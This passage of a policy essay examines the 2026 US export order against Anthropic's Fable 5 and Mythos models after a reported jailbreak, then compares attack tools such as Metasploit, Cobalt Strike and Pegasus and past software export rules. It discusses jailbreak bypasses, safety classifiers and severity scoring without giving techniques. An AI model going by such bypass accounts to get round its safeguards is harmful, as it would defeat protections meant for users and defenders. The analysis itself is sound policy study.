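That last detail comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had made defensive requests and received defensive answers, which in her view was not a bypass. She thought nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

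Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Nobody seems to have shown that she misdescribed it, but Anthropic had chosen her, and the administration objected to the choice. According to Kahn's follow-up article for Fortune (2026), Axios' source called her a "radical Democrat" and suggested that her involvement might have helped prompt the order. Her politics have no bearing on what the report contains, but an assessment by an expert both sides had accepted would have been harder to dismiss.

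Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who had supported the restriction of Mythos in April, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos and colleagues, 2026) in protest. The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. They also wanted any future rules to give developers time to fix problems. Axios counted over 40 signatories on June 14 (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026), and Kahn counted about 100 a day later.

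The number of signatures makes the case look better supported than it was. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report. They probably knew about it only from Anthropic or from her, so the hundred signatures were not independent checks of the report. But the signatories could judge from their own work whether finding flaws in a given piece of code is routine, and many of them used other models to do this every day.

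Their letter also helped Anthropic only in part. They wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good at these tasks". If so, the order made little sense, but Anthropic's warnings had been too strong. Anthropic instead argued that Mythos was unique and that the bypass had not given access to its unique capabilities. The AI Security Institute's tests in April support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unique more than they support the letter.

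### What the two sides dispute

In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, unnamed people on both sides gave conflicting accounts of what happened on June 12. Other outlets reported further disagreements.

| Question | Officials, Sacks and their sources | Anthropic and its sources |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials object before the launch? | They tried to get a delay and Anthropic declined | Anthropic gave notice and heard no objection |
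| Did Anthropic refuse a fix? | Amodei would neither fix the bypass nor withdraw the model | It never refused; the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw the model within 90 minutes |
| Could officials reach its leaders? | The company said Amodei was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| What did the bypass open? | Amazon and five other companies reached the model's full cyber abilities | It revealed minor flaws that other models also find |
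| Did suspected Chinese access play a part? | It was part of the reason, according to a source of Semafor's | The White House never raised it when discussing the bypass |

The accounts of the alleged refusal may conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic said publicly that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall, so it probably did resist withdrawing the model, but that is different from refusing to repair it. A company that has seen no details can switch a model off in 90 minutes, but it cannot repair much in that time.

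Some commentators who criticised the government thought Anthropic should have done that. Zvi wanted it to establish that developers withdraw a model when the government asks and argue afterwards, because a later request might be a good one. Uren thought the company should simply have agreed to reassess its guardrails, and advised it to stop talking about how dangerous its models were.

That advice would protect Anthropic's relations with the White House, but if the danger is real, it would leave the public less informed. Anthropic could instead have said before the launch which kinds of bypass would lead it to withdraw the model. It had said it expected jailbreaks, but not which ones it would treat as an emergency. Officials who had heard the warnings could therefore take its calm response as indifference. Sacks called the reaction "very much at odds with their branding" (quoted in Reece,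 2026). This hurt Anthropic's credibility, and would have done so even if the company was right about the bypass.

Earlier disputes between the administration and Anthropic may have influenced the export order. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, said the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives. Sacks denied any connection between the disputes and the order.

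Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, which looked like hostility towards Anthropic. But two weeks later officials also pressed OpenAI to limit its next model, so hostility may explain the abruptness of the order better than it explains why the government wanted control over such models.

Semafor's source said the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The Verge, which Zvi cites, found that the claim came from confusion with a brief incident some weeks earlier. Even if mistaken, the suspicion would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners and had fewer guardrails to bypass, but the letter did not mention it.

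### The legal authority and its weaknesses

Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department applies to dual-use goods and technology. The regulations let the department tell a single company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to particular customers in China, but never so broadly.

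The department also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the export rule also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal authority for the order plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical. Lutnick had cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but his order covered foreigners from every country and named no such use. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, which gave Anthropic another possible defence.

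A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. A customer sends text to Anthropic's computers and receives text back, but never gets the weights. The department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and in 2016 it had said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

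The government had two possible replies. The first was that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they contain what someone needs to build attack software. That would justify controls on those answers, but the order covered everything the models wrote. To defend it, the department would have had to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

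The other reply is that foreign developers can copy a model by training on its answers, so giving them access amounts to giving them the technology. Anthropic had often warned about such copying, and the government could have quoted those warnings in court. Harvard Law Review answers that the regulations do not treat releasing a compiled program to a foreigner as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. The mere possibility of copying a model should not make access to it an export either.

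A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Anthropic instead complied and negotiated. Zvi thought Anthropic would probably win if a judge ruled on the merits, but that suing would end most hope of a settlement. A legal victory months later does little for a company that is losing customers every day, so the government could get what it wanted without having to defend a weak legal theory.

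### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the risk that someone other than the approved user obtains a product). In return, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase that Lutnick did not explain. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

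The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts would also give Anthropic's monitoring more to detect.

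The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this side effect, although she had been too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique. She argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the organisations most in need of help would never qualify for Mythos 5 and now got a weaker model for some of their defensive work. She also expected other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid export orders themselves.

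Anthropic said Amazon's technique had produced only routine defensive work. If that is right, the new classifier made customers' work harder without stopping anything dangerous, and its main benefit was getting the model back on sale. If the government was right about the bypass, the classifier still inconvenienced customers but also provided some protection.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials could test both before a broad release. It would provide staff and computing resources for the tests and report significant jailbreaks quickly.

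Anthropic says that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covered the old safeguards too, it undermines the case for the order. But Anthropic is the only public source for it. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on leading models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

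### Who scores a jailbreak

In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, that would have given the two sides a shared way to rate the bypass in June. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. In Anthropic's retests, Amazon's technique added nothing to existing tools, which would make it a CJS-0. On that rating, the government would have shut down a leading model over a finding in the lowest category.

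That result is only as reliable as the retests. Anthropic, a party to the dispute, drafted the scale and ran the comparison that decides the score, and the scale supports its position. Its partners in the project add other expertise, but the largest of them also sell AI.

While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed judging jailbreaks by four measures, as Anthropic's scale does: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works for, whether it holds up over long tasks, how dangerous the released material is, and how many people could obtain the technique. Unlike Anthropic, CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported attack and try it on models from across the industry before the government decides how to respond. Officials could then choose a patch, identity checks or a complete withdrawal, depending on the result. This would have required the government to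 produce the kind of evidence it never published about Fable 5.

Anthropic has said it would begin countermeasures immediately against the most severe jailbreaks and have people watching for reports around the clock. The scale helps engineers decide what to fix first, but because Anthropic has not named a level at which it would take a model off sale, the scale would not have settled the argument between Lutnick and Amodei.

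When it published the scale, Anthropic also described more exactly what it wants Fable 5 to block. The model is allowed to find flaws that other widely available models can find, though the safety margin still blocks many such requests. Anthropic tries to block requests to find flaws that are beyond those other models. This boundary will move as competitors improve, so a request that counts as dangerous one month may be acceptable a few months later. In July Anthropic also planned to block professional attack simulations until it could better identify legitimate users. In October it took a step towards identifying them by opening a wider verification programme.

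Besides Amazon's reported bypass, Kovacs describes in SecurityWeek another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the examples had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, public information. As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and expert testers were still looking for one. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security problems, to collect further findings.

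### Licensing without a published standard

President Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary programme for testing leading models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order expressly said it did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing", yet provided for a government benchmark that a licensing system would need. Sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case. The testing process did not exist yet and, according to Zvi, was not due until July 31.

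On June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the voluntary programme was really a system of compulsory approval.

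The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration completed its framework for such models in early August but did not publish it. In September, Public Citizen and the R Street Institute, which seldom agree about regulation, were among the groups that signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

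A secret standard makes the burden of proof heavier, because a developer can't know what evidence would satisfy it. It also makes favouritism hard to detect, since outsiders can't tell whether officials delayed one model and passed another because of the risks or because of who made them. In Zvi's summary, Neil Chilson compares approval without standards to a beauty contest in which companies compete to please the regulator. When Amodei asked for a power to block models, he also asked for protections against such favouritism, but the system his company helped prompt lacks them.

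### How the weapon framing moved the burdens

Anthropic had decided for itself that Fable 5's safeguards were good enough to sell the model. After June it had to expect that officials would want convincing too. This is closer to how governments treat aircraft and drugs, and it answers the complaint that developers judge the safety of their own models. But unlike Anthropic, an aircraft manufacturer can read the safety rules before it designs its product.

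The weapon framing mattered most in judging how serious the bypass was. If Fable 5 is a cyberweapon held back by a safeguard, any bypass is alarming, whatever it lets users do. Sacks could treat the existence of a bypass as enough to show that it was serious, while Anthropic had to show, model by model, that the same help was available elsewhere. The government had Amazon's report and its own testers, so it could have been asked for at least one example of something that Fable 5 would do with the bypass and weaker models would not.

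The framing also supported suspending the model while the facts were uncertain, which can be reasonable. Suppose a universal jailbreak would cause $100 million of damage a day and a suspension costs users $10 million a day. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is universal exceeds 10%. An official who had just heard about the bypass might honestly have put the chance above that. But the estimate should fall with every day of testing that fails to extend the technique, and the suspension should end once the estimate drops below 10%. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice" and set no such threshold. Under Anthropic's own proposal, an emergency restriction would have lapsed after a set period unless a court upheld it.

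Anthropic's warnings do not seem to fully explain what happened. Sacks took his opening premise from them, and they probably made an abrupt shutdown easier to defend. But OpenAI had spoken about risk roughly an eighth as often in the same year, and two weeks later it too was releasing its new model only to customers the government had vetted.

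## Metasploit and Cobalt Strike: attack tools sold to defenders

David Sacks defended the export order by calling Fable 5 a cyberweapon with a hole in its guardrails. Security companies have openly sold software for breaking into computers for many years, mostly for penetration testing. A penetration tester attacks a client's systems with the client's permission and reports what worked, so the client can fix the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. Dan Farmer did this at the computer company Sun in the early 1990s. He told Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Dan Farmer*, that he asked first and then, over one winter holiday, broke into the workstations of the chief executive and all but one of the 50 vice presidents.

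Testers want tools that imitate real attackers because a list of installed updates does not prove that an attack would fail. Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* (2012) describes a case from August 2012, when attackers were using a new flaw in Java, which ran on billions of devices. The makers of the testing tool Metasploit wrote their own version of the attack and, when Oracle released a fix, used it to confirm that the fix worked. Public agencies also use such tools in exercises where one team attacks and another defends. But the software works equally well for people who use it without permission.

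### SATAN and the first objection

In April 1995 Farmer and the Dutch programmer Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned computers over a network, listed the known security flaws it found and explained how to fix them. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, quoted an industry newspaper that likened the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer had recently become head of security at Silicon Graphics. He left after the company, by his account, told him he could stay only if he limited SATAN to its customers, turned it into a company product or dropped it.

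The CERT Coordination Center (1995), which helps organisations respond to break-ins, acknowledged that the flaws were not new but objected that a widely available, easy-to-use tool for finding them "increases the level of threat" to sites that had not fixed them. The maker of a rival scanner replied on the security mailing list Bugtraq that "Crackers have their own tools anyways".

Both were probably right, but about different attackers. SATAN gave skilled intruders little, but it gave unskilled ones knowledge that, according to Brown, only dedicated administrators had known where to find. The same problem affects Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, which scores a model's help as zero if other tools already provide it. That is reasonable if those tools are as easy to use as the model, but if they are harder to use, collecting known flaws in one convenient place adds some risk.

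Farmer and Venema had also tried a form of staged release. Their schedule, preserved in Sun Managers' *Satan-where to find it*, was to give SATAN to selected experts on February 24, to selected major sites on March 15, and to everyone else on April 5. The documentation would become public on March 15. CERT used its early copy to tell administrators which flaws to fix first. Looking back in 2014, Farmer remarked that "the Internet survived", which is true but a low standard, and he did not estimate how many break-ins had begun with SATAN.

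### Metasploit and the case for publishing

HD Moore started Metasploit in 2003. Unlike SATAN, which only reported flaws, Metasploit supplies working code that exploits them, and it had about 900 such modules by 2012. Moore told Route Fifty that only criminals had good attack tools at the time and that he wanted to put defenders "on the same footing". He met a lot of resistance at first. He answered, "The bad guys don't use Metasploit", saying that they had their own tools and that almost all of its exploits had appeared in real attacks before Metasploit added them.

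He also argued on The Decibel Podcast that if researchers kept exploits private, software makers could ignore the flaws and their customers would have no way to pressure them. He thought that only publishing exploits as widely as possible would make the companies take security seriously.

The security company Rapid7 bought the project in October 2009 and kept a free version alongside its paid ones. In Rapid7's interview *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), Moore recalls that in 2003 people did not consider Metasploit safe, or in many cases legal, to use. Metasploit had about 33,000 users at the time of the sale, and within a year or two 200,000 to 300,000 people were downloading it each month. He also says "We definitely got value out of the controversy". Critics suspect Anthropic of seeking the same benefit, though other people raised the alarm about Metasploit.

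Rapid7 still defends the practice. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* describes its aim as making "accessible to all" capabilities that would otherwise be used mainly by criminals. Opponents reply that this saves criminals money. TechRadar's *Security community tools help intruders* argues that defenders have long tried to make intrusions more expensive, and that public tools remove one of the expenses. Intezer's *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020) found very little evidence for either view, but stated with certainty that more and more attackers were relying on openly published tools.

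Moore's claim that criminals do not use Metasploit is no longer true, if it ever was. According to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Metasploit accounted for more than 10% of the control servers the company detected for tools of this kind in 2025, second only to Cobalt Strike. A control server is the computer from which an intruder or a tester directs the machines they have entered. Some of those servers belonged to legitimate testers, but the count does not separate them from servers run by criminals. Recorded Future believes that both groups use most of the tools it tracks.

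The best statistics on publishing exploits concern timing. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) studied 473 flaws that attackers exploited in 2019 and compared how fast attackers and defenders moved over 15 months. Attackers were ahead for about nine of those months, or 12 when exploit code was released before the patch. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that exploitation began 98 days earlier on average when the code was released first, and concluded that releasing it before a patch harms defenders.

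*Responsible Exposure?*, by Cyentia's research partner Kenna Security, concedes that published code may only help antivirus companies notice attacks that were already happening. Researchers may also write early code for the flaws that attackers want most. Even so, Cyentia's finding is a good reason to wait for a repair before publishing, and a weaker reason not to publish at all. Rapid7 usually gives the software's maker 60 days' private notice, with a possible 30 more, but it publishes after about 72 hours if attackers are already using the flaw, whether or not a repair exists.

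### Cobalt Strike: vetted buyers and stolen copies

Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, simulates an intruder who has already got into a network and wants to stay there and explore. Its seller checks buyers before granting a licence, so it is a closer parallel than Metasploit to the vetted access through which Anthropic supplies Mythos 5.

Criminals got round the vetting by taking older versions of the program, disabling the licence checks and distributing the copies on illegal marketplaces. Recorded Future adds that leaked source code has long been available. Vetting controlled the first sale but had no effect on copies, which was a bigger weakness than any approval of the wrong customers.

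Microsoft reports that hackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike in their 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service, taking over more than 80% of its IT system and forcing an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Over two years, hackers used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* links cracked copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays, on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* lists state-backed groups from Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran among the users. These figures show how popular the tool was with attackers, but not how much harm it added, because some of them would have managed with something else.

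The vetting also kept out some defenders. A critic in Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) objected that the previous owner had put restrictions on selling to cybersecurity vendors. Vendors that build detection products could use a copy to study, but a criminal with a pirated version could have had easier access than they did. Katie Moussouris made a similar complaint about access to Mythos 5.

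Defenders of open publication have cited Cobalt Strike to support their case. The blog post *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) answered a critic of free attack tools by pointing out that testers and real attackers were both using Cobalt Strike very actively, although it was not free. The example shows that attackers can get around restrictions, but not that restrictions are useless, since nobody knows how many more criminals would have used Cobalt Strike if they could have downloaded it legally.

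### The crackdown and the 80% figure

In 2023 Fortra, the software company that bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, began a campaign against the illegal copies with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a non-profit through which healthcare organisations share warnings about threats. On March 31 a federal court in New York allowed the three to pursue the servers that criminals were using. They could notify internet providers and national response teams, which then helped take the servers offline.

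Police followed with a larger operation in June 2024, after a three-year investigation. The UK's National Crime Agency, which led the operation, acted against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of those instances (86%) were offline.

In March 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* announced that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra gave neither the starting number nor its method of counting. ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* adds that the figure refers to copies observed on a daily basis. A daily count can fall because servers are removed sooner, even if criminals start as many as before. If criminals start ten servers every day and each runs for 35 days, about 350 are running on any given day. If each runs for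 only seven days, about 70 are running, which is 80% fewer.

Faster removal probably explains part of the real decline. Fortra reported that the average time from detection to takedown had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Faster takedowns are useful because an attacker who loses a server has to stop and set up another, but they don't mean that attacks fell by 80%.

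Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers, counts how many it identifies over each six months. Two editions of Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) allow a comparison between Cobalt Strike and Sliver, a free penetration testing tool:

| Control servers identified | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 5,284 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 5,355 |
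| January to June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 4,118 |

The earlier edition of Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* shows that Cobalt Strike remained the most common program on the list throughout 2025, although Fortra had announced the 80% fall in March. Recorded Future, using a different method, saw only a "slight decline" that year. Neither organisation counts what Fortra counted, so these results do not refute the company's figure, but they suggest that it overstated the change in criminals' habits.

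The large fall came in the first half of 2026, when Spamhaus found 68% fewer Cobalt Strike servers than in the previous six months. Spamhaus does not know whether the cause was the crackdown, attackers switching to other tools, or both. Growth in Sliver servers offset almost half of the decline. The combined number of servers for the two tools fell by 23%, less than the 30% fall in malicious control servers of every kind. The campaign may well have made Cobalt Strike less attractive to criminals, but there is little sign that it reduced their use of such tools in general. Bob Erdman, a Fortra executive, had told ITPro that some attackers would turn to other tools and that others would move their servers to places where Fortra and the police would find them harder to reach.

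### Who answered for the abuse

The authorities and the companies held the hackers responsible. Kovacs reports that the 2023 campaign included lawsuits against the hackers, and Fortra took part as an injured party because they had stolen its software. In 2024 the police treated Fortra as a partner. Computing's *Cobalt Strike servers disrupted in major cybercrime operation* describes Fortra's cooperation as a way to protect the legitimate use of its tools.

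No regulator required the makers of Metasploit or Cobalt Strike to prove that their products were safe before selling them, although export rules cover some software of this kind. When illegal copies of Cobalt Strike spread, the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to stop them. Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC had to convince a judge that criminals were running the copies on particular servers. Nobody had to show that selling Cobalt Strike did more good than harm. Anthropic was in nearly the opposite position in June 2026, when the government restricted Fable 5 without publishing any evidence.

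The lenient treatment of Fortra is partly defensible, because thieves made the copies and Fortra helped to remove them and added new licensing controls. But it was easy to foresee that criminals would want a program that imitates their attacks, and 11 years passed between its launch and the court order. Hospitals and the police suffered much of the harm in the meantime. Making sellers liable for stolen copies would give them a stronger reason to make their software hard to crack, but it would also favour free tools like Sliver, which anyone can download without a seller's approval.

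### What changes when the product is a guarded model

Cobalt Strike's makers never told the public that its capability was too dangerous for ordinary people to have, or asked the state to control it. Metasploit's makers said that everyone should have what attackers have. So neither had to explain how it could sell something it had warned about, and when criminals misused the tools, nobody could quote the sellers' own warnings against them, as Sacks did with Anthropic's. This probably helped them keep their credibility, but it isn't evidence of how safe their products were.

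The argument that attackers already have the methods applies to the bypass that Amazon found, if Anthropic's tests are right, but not to Mythos. A company that says its product is uniquely able to find unknown flaws cannot also defend releasing it without restrictions by saying that criminals can already do the same.

The main difference between the products is that a Cobalt Strike customer receives a complete program, while Fable 5 stays on computers that Anthropic controls. A cracked copy of Cobalt Strike from years ago can go on working whatever Fortra does to the current version. Fortra and its partners could not recall such copies, and after two years of work they had reduced the number but not eliminated them. Anthropic can watch how customers use Fable 5, repair its safeguards or withdraw it, as it did in June.

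Anthropic can shut off a jailbroken account, whereas Fortra has no way to switch off a stolen copy of Cobalt Strike. It is therefore reasonable to expect more of Anthropic and to hold it responsible for noticing misuse and stopping it. Anthropic's control depends on keeping the model's weights secret. Someone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers or monitoring, and Anthropic would have to hunt for copies, as Fortra does.

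## Intrusion software and spyware: programs licensed like arms

No regulator had to approve Metasploit or Cobalt Strike, but governments have sometimes regulated software as they regulate weapons, first encryption and later tools for breaking into computers.

### Encryption on the Munitions List

Until 1996 the United States kept strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, on the same Munitions List as tanks and missiles. A company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and officials readily approved only weak versions. Netscape therefore made a web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a researcher in France found a key in eight days using idle computers at research institutions.

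The rule was also hard to apply to code, which people could print. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers, but not a disk with the same code. Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet, and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

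President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods at the end of 1996, and the department lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000. Some of the damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak export keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

Encryption was a fairly easy case because its main use is protection. Software that breaks into computers is harder to defend, and governments returned to the question in 2013.

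### The Wassenaar controls of 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, to coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Members set a common list by consensus, and each then writes its own rules. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that spied on dissidents, the members added controls on "intrusion software".

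To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that the program runs instructions from outside.

The members controlled the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software, and the systems and software for creating, operating or delivering it, which could include products like Cobalt Strike. They did not control intrusion software itself, because if they had, a traveller with an infected laptop could have counted as an arms exporter.

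The control on knowledge caused most of the trouble. Researchers often prove that a flaw is serious by writing an exploit, and many exploits meet the definition of intrusion software because they make a program run instructions supplied from outside. Explaining the exploit to a foreign software maker so that it can fix the flaw may then count as exporting knowledge for developing intrusion software.

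In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a broad version of the rule, which would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. Officials would normally have refused licences for products that included or supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. The department received almost 300 comments. Google wrote that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers in different countries constantly discuss flaws. Like the 2026 order against Anthropic, the rule would have applied to foreigners inside the United States, so a conversation in one office could have needed a licence.

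The department answered that nobody would need a licence to describe a flaw, only to pass on knowledge of how to build an exploit, and that published information would stay exempt. This did little to reassure researchers, because a responsible researcher tells the software's maker privately and publishes later. The exemption therefore favoured people who published an exploit immediately over those who gave the maker time to fix the flaw.

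The controls were already doing some harm elsewhere. In September 2015 HP withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the controls was difficult to comply with. Contestants would have shown working attacks on phones for prizes, and the manufacturers would have learned what to fix.

### The renegotiation and the American rule of 2021

Katie Moussouris, then an executive at the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, campaigned against the draft. In early 2016 the United States agreed to renegotiate the controls themselves, and she joined its delegation as a technical expert. In 2026 she read Amazon's report on Fable 5 for Anthropic.

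In December 2017 the members exempted knowledge exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The members also narrowed the control on software by replacing "operation" with "command and control".

The Commerce Department published its new rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. Exporters can send most controlled cybersecurity products to most countries without a licence, but they need one for many government customers in countries such as China and Russia. They also need one if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the product on a computer without its owner's permission.

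| Transfer by an American company or researcher | 2015 draft | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an exploit to a German software maker so it can repair the flaw | Licence | No licence |
| Explaining it to a French colleague in a California office | Licence | No licence |
| Selling a system for controlling intrusion software to the Chinese government | Licence | Licence |

The 2015 draft failed because it identified dangerous exports by what the software or knowledge could do. Defenders need to know how an attack works to stop it, so a rule based on capability also restricts them. The later rules depend mainly on who receives the export and why.

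That test is better but easier to cheat, because an official can examine a program to see what it does but has to rely largely on the exporter and the buyer to learn what they intend to do with it. The exemptions helped researchers but did nothing to ensure that officials would refuse a sale to an abusive government. The European Union rewrote its export rules for surveillance technology in 2021, yet Human Rights Watch (2026) found that member states had kept exporting the technology to countries where it probably contributed to abuses.

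### NSO Group and its licences

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that secretly takes over a phone and can collect messages, track the owner's location, and turn on the camera and microphone. Some versions infect the phone without the owner tapping anything. NSO says it sells Pegasus only to governments, and it needs a defence export licence from Israel for those sales. These controls are among the closest that any software company has faced to those on weapons, because both the seller and a government ministry vet the buyer.

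NSO has often cited this arrangement in its defence. In its 2021 *NSO Transparency Report*, the company said it was "closely regulated" by export authorities in Israel, Bulgaria and Cyprus. It added that Israel's Defence Ministry makes its own assessment of customers' human rights records, and that NSO had turned down more than $300 million in possible sales after its own reviews. In a press release about the report, NSO claimed that its vetting standards "far exceed" the export requirements of many countries.

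NSO made the same argument to the Pall Mall Process, a French and British project to develop rules for commercial hacking tools. The company called itself a "regulated defense technology provider operating under stringent export licensing requirements", according to The Record. French and British officials said they had not invited NSO to take part.

NSO's Pegasus spyware has a long record of misuse. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with ten other organisations, describes its use against relatives and associates of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi around the time of his murder, and against 30 pro-democracy protesters in Thailand and 35 journalists, activists and lawyers in Jordan. These organisations oppose NSO, but some of the evidence comes from the company itself. The brief quotes NSO's 2021 admission that failures in its screening had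 led to human rights violations. According to a TechCrunch headline in Access Now's list of press coverage, NSO also admitted in court documents to cutting off 10 customers for abuse.

Ten terminations show that NSO sometimes enforced its conditions, but also that at least ten customers abused Pegasus after passing its vetting. Abuse has continued. *Targeting Democracy*, published in October 2026 by The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests.

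After journalists published a large investigation of Pegasus in July 2021, Al-Monitor (2021) reported that Israel's Defence Ministry promised "appropriate action" if it found that NSO had broken the terms of its licences, but did not explicitly announce an investigation. A year earlier, people supported by Amnesty International had asked a Tel Aviv court to order the ministry to revoke NSO's export licence. The Jerusalem Post reported that the ministry persuaded the court to close almost the whole hearing to the public. The court ruled for the ministry and NSO, a decision that Amnesty International's *Court rejects bid to revoke notorious spyware firm NSO Group's export licence* (2020) called "disgraceful". Because so much of the hearing was closed, the public could not judge how carefully the ministry had checked NSO's customers.

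A licence covers the decision to sell, but most of the harm comes after the sale. It is unclear how much NSO can see of what its customers do with its spyware. Access Now quotes the company saying at one time that it could not get enough data to establish misuse, and at another that it would be "impossible to act" without being able to check. Employees told the New Yorker that they received a report of every phone hacked.

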